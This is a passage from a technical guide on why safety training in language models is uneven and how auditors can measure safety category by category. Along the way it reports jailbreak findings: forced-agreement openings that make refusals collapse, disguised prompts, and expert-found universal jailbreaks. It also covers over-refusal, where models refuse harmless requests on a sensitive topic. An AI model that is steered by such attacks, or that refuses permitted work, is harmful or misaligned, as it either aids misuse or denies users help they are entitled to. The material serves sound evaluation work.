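The first training step shows why this distance matters. The model is still identical to its reference copy, so the quantity inside the DPO loss is zero for every pair and all examples have equal weight in the update. Each example moves the last layer's weights towards its own vector if the label is Yes and away from it if the label is No, so the update is proportional to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. If the model represents the two groups of statements similarly, their contributions mostly cancel.

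Im and Li's first theorem extends this to later steps. Written in terms of the distance, it is

$$\|W(t) - W(0)\| \;\le\; 6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$$

where $W(t)$ is the last layer after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the DPO constant. The bound holds with high probability if the vectors are not too spread out and the steps are small. As an upper limit, it can't prove that distinguishable behaviours learn faster. A second theorem adds a guaranteed minimum rate of improvement that also grows with the distance, but it needs each group of vectors to be tightly clustered and covers only a limited number of steps.

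The experimental results match the theory. Im and Li trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B on five personas, one at a time. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable persona (a belief in Buddhism) and slowest for the least distinguishable (a belief in average utilitarianism). The order was the same on both training and test statements when they trained all the model's parameters, and results were similar for Mistral-7B.

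An auditor who logs only rewards would miss this effect. Its nearest counterpart in GRPO is the length of $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$, which the auditor can find only by measuring gradients.

### Priority levels when behaviours train together

Now let several behaviours share one training run. Write $b_i$ for the difference between the two average vectors of behaviour $i$, and $\bar b$ for the average of all the $b_i$. The first update is proportional to $\bar b$, and it improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to the dot product $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Im and Li scale this to get the priority level

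$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$.

Take two invented behaviours, refusing fraud requests (A) and refusing to misuse a tool (B), in a model whose hidden states have just two dimensions. Let $b_A = (10, 0)$ and $b_B = (0, 5)$, so A is twice as distinguishable as B. Then $\bar b = (5, 2.5)$, which has length 5.59, and

$$P_A = \frac{5 \times 10}{5.59 \times 10} = 0.89, \qquad P_B = \frac{2.5 \times 5}{5.59 \times 10} = 0.22$$

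A has four times the priority of B with only twice the distinguishability, because the length of $b_A$ counts once in forming the update and again in measuring its effect. Keeping the length of $b_B$ at 5 and changing its direction gives:

| $b_B$ | Relation to A | $P_A$ | $P_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | partly shared | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| (0, 5) | unrelated | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| (−3, 4) | partly opposed | 0.87 | −0.06 |

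In the last row, the first update makes B slightly worse, although half the training examples teach B. B's priority also depends on the mixture of examples. It would be zero if B's examples had 1.2 times the weight of A's, and positive if they had more than that.

Im and Li tested the idea on pairs of personas. When the two personas were far apart in priority (feigned concern for humans, paired with risk seeking), the loss fell clearly faster for the higher-priority one. When they were close in priority (a desire to influence the world, paired with a belief in Islam), the two loss curves stayed close together. Both results held when they trained the whole model.

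This setup differs greatly from RL on safety prompts. The answers were single words, the theory covers only the last layer, and the priority formula is exact only for the first update. Im and Li expect similar effects in RL but say this needs separate investigation. In RL, a behaviour could be highly distinguishable and still get no update if the model never samples an acceptable answer. The loss curves also cover only a single pass through the data, so it's unclear whether the slow personas would have caught up.

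### Interference

A negative priority level is a case of interference. Its effects can last longer in RL than in DPO, because a prompt on which the model gets worse also provides less training signal. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described this combination of interference and reduced training signal in small RL problems. They named it after the ray fish, which their diagram of learning paths resembles.

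Their simplest case has two prompts with two possible answers each, and one parameter that both prompts share and pull in opposite directions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success probabilities, and let $a_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. Under RL they change at the rates

$$\dot p_1 = 2a_1^2 - a_1 a_2, \qquad \dot p_2 = 2a_2^2 - a_1 a_2$$

The first term is a prompt's own progress and the second is the interference. The first prompt gets worse whenever $a_1$ is less than half of $a_2$. Suppose the model starts at 5% on the first prompt and 50% on the second. Under these equations, the first drops to about 2% and begins to recover only when the second has reached about 96%. It then needs more than three times as long to reach 50% as it would have needed alone.

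Schaul and colleagues found that the long plateaus disappear if each prompt has its own parameters. They also disappear under supervised learning, even though the two prompts conflict just as much, because a prompt with a low success probability still produces a strong update. With eight tasks instead of two, runs went through several plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

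A language model has billions of parameters and might avoid such conflicts. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO on mathematics. The first experiments used two problems, one hard and one easy. The easy problem was either related or unrelated to the hard one, judged by how similar their texts were, and the model solved both kinds of easy problem about equally often before this training. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when the unrelated problem was added than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The paper is inconsistent about the related problem, because the main text reports slightly faster learning but a figure caption says the hard problem took many more steps than it did alone.

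They then used 256 hard problems, each with no correct answer in 128 attempts, and mixed in problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. The table gives the results on the hard problems. "Guided" is their remedy.

| Training problems | Correct per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
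| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard + guided | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard + guided + 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard + guided + 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems removed most of the gain per attempt. Some of this could be dilution, since adding easy problems to a run of fixed length leaves fewer attempts for each hard one. The two-problem experiment is better evidence of interference, because the related and unrelated problems took up the same share of training but had different effects.

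The remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and an instruction to continue from there. Qu and colleagues chose the shortest opening from which the starting model succeeded at least once, and trained on equal numbers of guided and unguided copies of each problem. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text. What it learns on the guided copies carries over to the unguided ones, apparently because it often revisits the given steps while reasoning. When instructed not to repeat those steps, the model did better on the guided copies and worse on the unguided ones.

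After supervised finetuning on the full human solutions, the model's success rate was only 2.0% per attempt, and adding RL afterwards made hardly any more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary RL did. On NarrativeQA, by contrast, Razin and colleagues found that demonstrations before RL fixed the problem. Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to the style of the human solutions, which differs from the way the model reasons. Demonstrations of good refusals are much closer to what a chat model already writes, so the NarrativeQA result may be the better guide for safety, though neither experiment tests this.

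Interference can also remove abilities a model had before RL. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, stored correct answers from the starting model and found that these answers became steadily less probable during RL on mathematics. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy per attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share of questions it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Average accuracy can therefore rise sharply even when the model gets worse on some prompts.

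All this evidence comes from mathematics, where each problem needs its own solution. Refusals on different topics are much more alike, so training on one topic may well help with another. In safety training, the first conflict to look for is between prompts that need opposite responses, such as a request for help committing fraud and a harmless question about how banks detect it.

### Caution before correctness

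Some behaviours are easier to learn because the same answer works for many prompts. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to answer questions without making things up. For short questions, a model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for saying it didn't know, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one.

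They followed one of the models, MiMo-7B, on TriviaQA's trivia questions over 140 training steps. Before step 40, the share of wrong answers (the hallucination rate) fell sharply while accuracy barely rose. Accuracy began to climb steadily only after the hallucination rate levelled off.

The rewards help to explain this order. Admitting ignorance has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the chance of a correct guess is below 10%. The small reward of 0.1 can also produce as large an update as the reward for a correct answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If one of eight answers is "I don't know" and the other seven are wrong, the admission gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. The model can also use the same few words, "I don't know", for every question, whereas it has to learn or recall each correct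 answer separately.

By the end of the main run, MiMo's hallucination rate on TriviaQA fell from 61.5% to 27.9% and its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 45.9%. The share of answers that were neither right nor wrong rose from 2% to about 26%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, the hallucination rate fell from 51.1% to 14.2% while accuracy rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%, so almost all of the improvement came from the model being more cautious. In one run of the other model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 2.7% to 0.7%.

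The model's caution also depended on the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When no test prompt included this instruction, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

The training curve covers one model on one dataset, and saying "I don't know" is not the same as refusing a harmful request. But a standard refusal can be reused across prompts as easily as "I don't know", so a safety run could follow the same course. A steep early fall in harmful answers would then show that the model has learned to decline, but not that it can tell which requests to decline. To check that, the report of a safety run also has to show the over-refusal curve for harmless requests on the same topics.

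### The first tokens of a refusal

Training can also be uneven within a single answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly at the first few tokens of its answer. Later in the answer, the model predicts nearly the same next tokens as it did before safety training. So if something forces the answer to begin with agreement, the model tends to comply.

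In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this by what the base model can already do. Once a refusal has begun with "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training will usually finish it. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives the next token of a demonstrated refusal. Supervised finetuning raises that token's score at a rate proportional to $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.02 for the first token and 0.95 for a later one, the later token's score rises about a twentieth as fast. They prove that the updates stay concentrated on the early tokens over many steps, for both supervised finetuning and DPO, if the steps are small and the later tokens are nearly certain.

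In a test of this assumption on 256 harmful instructions with two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5, a later token still gets half the maximum signal. The measurements therefore support a weaker signal later in the answer, but the theorem's near-zero signal is an idealization.

The argument for RL is different because the reward applies to the whole answer. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the gradient concentrates on the positions where the answer becomes harmful or harmless and vanishes after them. If every likely continuation of a half-written refusal would earn the same reward, the remaining tokens don't affect the reward and their expected gradient is zero, just as a silent group produces no gradient. GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, so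 a single update does change the later ones, but these changes average out over many samples.

The preference data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the answers in preference datasets at various points and found that the difference between the better and worse answers often lies in the early tokens.

If Young is right, moving the decision should also move the training effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then commits to a decision and only then replies. This model differed most from a version without the safety training around the decision. The differences were smaller across the assessment, and there were almost none towards the end of the reply. The early tokens of a normal refusal probably matter only because the model makes its decision there.

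An auditor who measures the refusal rate from the start of the answer can see it reach 100% while the rest of the answer has hardly changed. The auditor can check for this by also plotting the share of answers in which the model returns to a refusal after an unsafe opening.

### Behaviour that returns quickly

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) showed in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that models relearn a behaviour faster if they once had it, even when tests no longer detect it. They call this the rehearsal priming effect. A fast learning curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the current training is strong.

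The experiment had three stages of supervised finetuning. The first taught a behaviour, such as safe answers to malicious prompts, for a varying number of steps. The second trained on the opposite behaviour until the model's score was back near its original level. The third repeated the first. Although all models entered the third stage with about the same score, those with a longer first stage improved faster. The result held for safety, for positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave broadly. Bad behaviour therefore also came back quickly after further training had removed it.

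Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for several results in this section. Let $p$ be the probability, at any point in an answer, that the finished answer will be acceptable. They show that a small update changes the overall score by an amount proportional to two factors. One is $p(1-p)$, which also appears in the equations for RL. The other measures how much the update favours the next tokens typical of acceptable answers over those typical of unacceptable ones. Two models can have the same $p$ but differ in the second factor. The first stage seems to leave models with such a difference, though the researchers could not measure it directly in models of this size.

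In related work, Im and Li found that DPO pushed the vectors of Yes and No statements further apart, and that the trained model then learned the reversed preferences faster than the untrained one. On a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, training on reversed labels undid most of the effect of DPO within 100 steps.

A region that improves rapidly during RL may be recovering behaviour that the model learned in supervised finetuning or an earlier round of RL, and that later training suppressed. Running the region's probe prompts on the checkpoints from before and after each earlier stage can show which. If the score was once high and then fell, how quickly it rises now is weak evidence of how strong the current signal is.

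### What to plot during a run

The held-out probes can be used to plot one curve for each combination of behaviour and region, for example refusals of fraud requests in Swahili. Over-refusal, recovery from an unsafe opening, and prompts without the usual system instruction should have separate curves. With 300 probes and one answer each, an estimate of a true 10% rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a change of three points between two checkpoints may be noise.

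Early progress is hard to see on a chart of percentages. A rise from 0.1% to 1% looks flat, but it multiplies the odds by about ten, as does a rise from 50% to 91%. Plotting the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives both changes about the same height. When none of $n$ answers is acceptable, $\ln\frac{0.5}{n+0.5}$ can serve as a placeholder, with the point marked as a limit.

Very rare behaviour needs a measure that doesn't rely on sampling. If the chance of an acceptable answer triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, 64 samples will still contain no acceptable answer about 83% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues' method can detect such a change. It involves storing several good and several bad answers for each probe before training, then calculating the log-probability that the model gives them at each checkpoint. The measure to use is the gap between good and bad answers, because the log-probability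 of a stored answer can also fall when the model merely finds a different good answer.

A slow curve and a stuck one can look identical in the percentage of acceptable answers. Together with the signal log, the stored answers usually separate them:

| Acceptable answers | Groups in the signal log | Gap between stored good and bad answers | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rising or flat | Some have mixed rewards | Widening | Slow |
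| Near zero, flat | Almost all silent and unacceptable | Unchanged | Stuck for lack of signal |
| Flat or falling | Many have mixed rewards | Shrinking | Interference, or a reward that favours bad answers |
| Near 100%, flat | Almost all silent and acceptable | Wide | Finished |

For a region in the second or third state, a short side experiment gives a firmer answer. It continues training a copy of the checkpoint on that region alone, with as many attempts per prompt as in the main run. If the curve rises, the other prompts were holding it back. Schaul and colleagues measure interference as the cosine of the angle between two regions' gradients, which can help identify those prompts. A negative value means that an update for one region harms the other.

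If the curve stays flat and the groups still provide no training signal, adding a hint to the prompt, as in POPE, can show whether acceptable answers appear. The hint for a refusal should be an instruction, such as a sentence from the relevant policy, rather than the refusal's opening words. A model given those words will nearly always complete the refusal, so all the answers would be acceptable and the group would again provide no training signal.

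If the groups have mixed rewards and the region still gets worse when trained alone, interference can't be the cause. The next step is to read the answers that earn the highest rewards.

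## Measuring safety category by category

An auditor who has only the finished model, and not its training curves, can still look for categories of request where it is less safe. The auditor sends the model harmful requests from many categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and counts the harmful answers in each. These counts show which categories the model fails in, but they don't explain why.

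An overall safety score can hide a weak category, just as the average reward can during training. If a model responds safely to 99% of harmful requests in each of nine categories and to 70% in a tenth, its overall score is still 96.1% when every category has the same number of prompts.

In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (a developer's published account of its tests), Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time on illegal and controlled substances, where Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. Anthropic had only just added this category, so its earlier set of tests could have missed the drop.

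### The procedure

1. Fix the categories before testing, and set the highest acceptable failure rate for each. If a signal log from training exists, use the same regions. Keep categories narrow, because "illegal activities" can average over fraud and drugs just as an overall score averages over everything.

2. Collect at least 300 harmful prompts per category, none of them from the training data, with a similar mix of severity and wording in each.

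3. Pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. A request for a phishing email could go with a request for a leaflet that teaches staff to recognize one. If the model never helps with the first kind but refuses 40% of the second, it is avoiding the topic, not judging the request.

4. Run every prompt with the system prompt that users will get, and again without it. Where possible, test both the bare model and the whole product with its filters.

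5. Compare the judge's verdicts with those of people, separately for each category.

6. Report the failure rate and the over-refusal rate for every category, each with an interval and the number of prompts. Name the worst category, then test it again on new prompts and report that result too.

### How many prompts each category needs

If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 prompts is $(1-f)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is 5.8%, so a category with no failures in 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of 5.8%. By the same standard, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Comparing two categories can take more prompts. An auditor needs about 590 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% failure rate and a 2% one.

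For an observed failure rate $\hat p$ in $n$ prompts, the Wilson interval works well even when failures are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

With 15 failures in 50 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 19% to 44%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width when there are no failures, so it gives no measure of uncertainty when readers most need one.

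Chance alone also makes equal categories look unequal. If ten categories all have a true failure rate of 5% and each is tested with 50 prompts, there is a 55% chance that at least one shows no failures. There is about a two in three chance that at least one shows a failure rate of 10% or more. On average, the worst of the ten has an observed rate of about 10%, twice its true rate, so the worst category needs a second test on new prompts.

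A shuffle test can check whether the differences between categories are larger than chance would produce. The auditor randomly reassigns the category labels among the prompts, say 10,000 times, and records the gap between the best and worst categories each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, and rewordings of one request are not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios and ten conversations generated from each. If $m$ is the number of conversations per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, $n$ conversations carry about as much information as

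$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 160 conversations are worth about 29. The shuffle test should then move whole scenarios between categories, not single conversations.

Intervals also make patchy alignment testable, since a model can be called patchy if at least one category meets a safety standard and at least one clearly fails it. For example, if the standard is a failure rate of at most 2% and each category has 300 independent prompts, a category with at most one failure meets the standard with 95% confidence. A category with 11 or more failures clearly fails, and one with 2 to 10 is undecided. With ten categories, the threshold for clear failure should rise to 14 to keep the chance of wrongly failing any category below 5%.

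With 300 prompts, many good categories will be in the undecided range. A category with a true failure rate of 1% averages three failures, which is too many to pass. With 1,000 prompts, the same category passes if it has 12 or fewer failures, which happens about 79% of the time.

### Checking the judge

Most large tests use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such judges are wrong. Its Chinese benchmark, C-SafeQA, starts from 269 risks in a company's safety policy. Each risk appears once as a question and once as a statement, which gives 538 prompts, and 21 kinds of disguise add 8,877 more. Four large models answered all the prompts, and seven specialized safety judges then labelled the answers.

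On the disguised prompts, the judge that caught the most unsafe answers, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 63.5% of them and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe ones. WildGuard wrongly flagged only 3.1% but caught just 23.1%. PolyGuard flagged 68.9% of the safe answers. If $s$ is the share of unsafe answers that a judge catches and $a$ the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then a category with a true unsafe rate of $f$ will show a rate of

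$$f_{\text{observed}} = s f + a(1-f)$$

Applying this formula to two categories, one with 1% unsafe answers and one with 20%, gives:

| True unsafe rate | Rate according to YuFeng-XGuard | Rate according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 22.6% | 7.1% |

Both judges turn a twentyfold difference into roughly a twofold one. An auditor who knows $s$ and $a$ can recover the true rate with $f = (f_{\text{observed}} - a)/(s - a)$, but needs separate values of $s$ and $a$ for each category. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers in every category, but catches 60% of unsafe answers about fraud and 20% of those about self-harm, it will flag 8.7% of fraud answers and 4.7% of self-harm answers when the true unsafe rate is 10% in both.

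Yang and colleagues also found that judges disagree with the reference labels much more often when prompts are disguised. Most judges disagreed on fewer than 8% of answers in most categories when prompts were undisguised, but with disguised prompts, every judge except PolyGuard disagreed on 14% to 24% of answers in every category, and PolyGuard disagreed far more often.

The method used to make the reference labels would be useful in an audit because it concentrates human checking on answers where models disagree. Three strong general-purpose models labelled every answer. People then checked 20% of the answers on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those with three different labels. Because models still supplied most of the labels, the error rates above partly measure disagreement between one set of models and another.

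Developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test and found that some of the errors came from the grader.

### Refusal rates do not measure safety

Counting refusals is cheaper than judging answers, since a program can search for phrases such as "I can't help". The four models that Yang and colleagues tested show why this is a poor substitute:

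| Model | Answers with refusal wording | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.7% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 11.1% |

Kimi refused nearly three times as often as DeepSeek and still gave more unsafe answers. A model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by correcting a false claim.

Yang and colleagues also report refusals by category. Among Qwen's safe answers, 77.7% of those about sexual and vulgar content contained refusal wording, compared with 70.2% of those about illegal activities. These figures leave out unsafe answers, so they can't be used to rank the categories by safety. They also don't measure over-refusal, because every prompt in the benchmark is risky and refusing it may be correct.

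Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, wrote 5,717 prompts in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a sample of 91 prompts from each of 11 categories. Refusal rates ranged from 5.5% for family matters (95% interval about 2% to 12%) to 53.8% for illegal goods and activities (about 44% to 64%), a difference far too large to be chance. They conclude that the data reveal safety gaps in Kazakh, including weaker safeguards for sexual and racist content.

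The conclusion doesn't follow, because a good model should answer some of these prompts. One about sexual content asks when breasts stop growing, and one about racism asks whether it is racist to tell someone to go back to their country. The keyword program also counted safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals, which may explain why health questions, such as one about feeling dizzy on standing up, had a refusal rate of 50.5%. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts are requests for help and that the program can't tell harmful compliance from good advice. To find a safety gap, someone would have to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless and judge the content of the answers.

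### Controlling for severity and wording

Categories also differ in the kinds of request they contain. Suppose a model fails on 10% of borderline requests and 2% of blatant ones, whatever the topic. If 80% of the fraud prompts are borderline, but only 20% of the weapons prompts are, the failure rates will be 8.4% for fraud and 3.6% for weapons. This difference comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

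To correct for this, each category's failure rate should be calculated separately for borderline and blatant requests, and the two rates averaged with the same weights in every category. With equal weights, fraud and weapons both have a failure rate of 6%. To separate borderline from blatant requests, people who haven't seen the results should rate every prompt for how much harm a full answer could do and how openly the prompt states its purpose. Differences in wording should be balanced in the same way. In the Kazakh data, 77% of the health prompts contain a question mark but only 14% of the family prompts do, so a model that handles questions and statements differently would seem to handle health and family differently.

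When there are too few prompts for each combination, a logistic regression can do the same job:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha_{\text{category}} + \beta \cdot \text{severity} + \gamma_{\text{wording}}$$

The values of $\alpha$ then compare the categories at equal severity and wording. This works only if the categories overlap in severity and wording. If every weapons prompt is blatant and every fraud prompt is borderline, no calculation can separate the effect of topic from the effect of severity, and the auditor has to write more prompts.

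Which category is worst depends on whether the auditor counts all policy violations or only answers that would be of practical use to someone causing harm. In C-SafeQA, illegal activities had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven categories on disguised prompts (18.3%) but the highest rate of useful answers (13.3%). For violence and terrorism, the figures were 20.9% and 7.7%. What counts as a violation also depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues count it as unsafe to translate a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures without adding a warning, but many developers would not.

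Unsafe rates differed little between the benchmark's seven broad categories, ranging from 18.3% to 23.6%. They varied far more by the kind of disguise, from about 6% to 91%. Rates for the 269 individual risks within the categories could still differ widely.

### Whether public benchmarks can replace the test

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard, using its results for 81 models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every prompt, and the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so these datasets are no longer useful for comparing the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67% and is still useful for comparing them.

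They then asked whether HarmBench's prompts measure a single tendency to refuse. The simplest version of this idea gives each model $i$ one ability $\theta_i$ and each prompt $j$ a difficulty $b_j$:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes prompt } j) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is how sharply the prompt separates stronger from weaker models. Stewart and colleagues fitted this formula and several alternatives to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. The best version with a single ability per model scored 0.322. Giving each model three abilities (one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer text, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted material) lowered the log-loss to 0.258, and giving it seven, one per topic, lowered it to 0.255.

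Copyright stands out because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it. But even after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from those inside a longer text still improved the predictions slightly. Apart from copyright, the correlations between the topic abilities were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, so a model that is safer than others on one of these topics is usually safer on the rest, but not reliably enough for a score on one topic to replace a score on another.

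Single scores can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. Matching them separately for each type of request reduced that to one. Most of the differences may have come from combining different types of request in one score, though the finer matching could also have hidden some real ones.

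The audit is a good reason to score categories separately, but it can't show that any particular model is unevenly aligned. If all 81 models did badly on a topic, the formula would rate its prompts as difficult and a single ability score per model could still fit the data, so the audit wouldn't reveal a weakness that all developers share. Comparing one model with others on the same prompts has the same limit, because a high failure rate across all the models may come from hard prompts or from a shared gap in training.

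### What developers publish

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with harmless requests from the same areas and languages as a control. The tests left out the extra filters that surround the model in normal use. Anthropic publishes the overall rates:

| | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
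| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai system prompt | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is 1.67 points behind Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas have equal weight and illegal substances account for more than half of the gap, Fable 5.1 is at least 13 points behind Opus 5 in that area. Illegal substances were therefore a weak point in two Anthropic models released in 2026.

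When the model fails, it tends to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it would not name a dose for injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, so some readers would attribute part of this gap to good harm-reduction advice. The system prompt removes most of the problem, which is a reason to test with and without it.

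Anthropic also publishes results by category for long conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushes towards harm. Without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. These scores can show a change within a category, but each category has its own grading rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing categories.

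OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports safety results by category, measured without the outer filters, alongside a measure of unnecessary refusals. Most of the prompts come from real conversations that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, because the older tests had become too easy. OpenAI points out that the scores are therefore not failure rates in normal use. A low score in one category may only mean that OpenAI found harder examples for it.

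Choosing prompts because older models failed on them also puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI says this about its jailbreak prompts, which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from how the prompts were selected. As a partial safeguard that other testers could copy, half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set come from an attacker that was not used to produce the training data.

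### The effort needed to break each category

A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how well a model resists a determined attacker. To test this more directly, UK AISI's experts posed as attackers for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and recorded how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards gives.

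For biological misuse, an expert broke one system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking a system released six months later took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found. An attack success rate measured with them would have missed the improvement, so an audit should also record how long it took to find each jailbreak.

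Most of this progress was limited to biological misuse. In the same system, UK AISI's experts needed much less time to find a jailbreak for other kinds of harmful request. Coverage was uneven within categories too, and systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Greater capability can help an attacker, for example if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

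UK AISI gives three reasons for the unevenness, none of which involves the training signal. Companies put very different amounts of effort into their defences. Some defences, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because strict blocking there affects fewer ordinary users.

The tests also covered whole systems, so filters added for biology, rather than RL finetuning, could account for the entire gap between biological misuse and other requests. The requests that systems answered directly are better evidence about the models, because the model complied and no filter stopped it, but UK AISI doesn't report how many there were.

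Some defences have since become stronger. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that contractors spent about 74 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards in 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. It also reports that the model without added safeguards had lapses on requests about illegal substances, even plain ones. These are different kinds of test, but both results matter to someone deciding where the product is safe.

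### Differences between languages

Anthropic combines results from seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) into one rate, which could hide a poor result in one of them. For Mythos Preview, *Section 8* reports minimal differences between the seven. But all of them have a lot of text online, so this result is little evidence of how the model behaves in Kazakh or Swahili.

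The Kazakh study can't fill this gap because it tested GPT-4o only in Kazakh. Zaghouani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, XSafety, which found that models can become more likely to comply with a harmful request when it is made in a different language. Their dataset includes an English translation of every prompt, so anyone with access could run the prompts in English and compare the results.

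Comparing the same request in two languages also keeps severity mostly constant. Suppose an auditor tests 300 harmful requests in both English and Kazakh, and 20 fail only in Kazakh while 6 fail only in English. If the language made no difference, these 26 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Requests that fail in both languages or in neither don't affect the comparison. Native speakers should check that the translations sound natural, and the auditor should check the judge separately in each language, since a judge that misses harmful answers in Kazakh would make the model look safer there.

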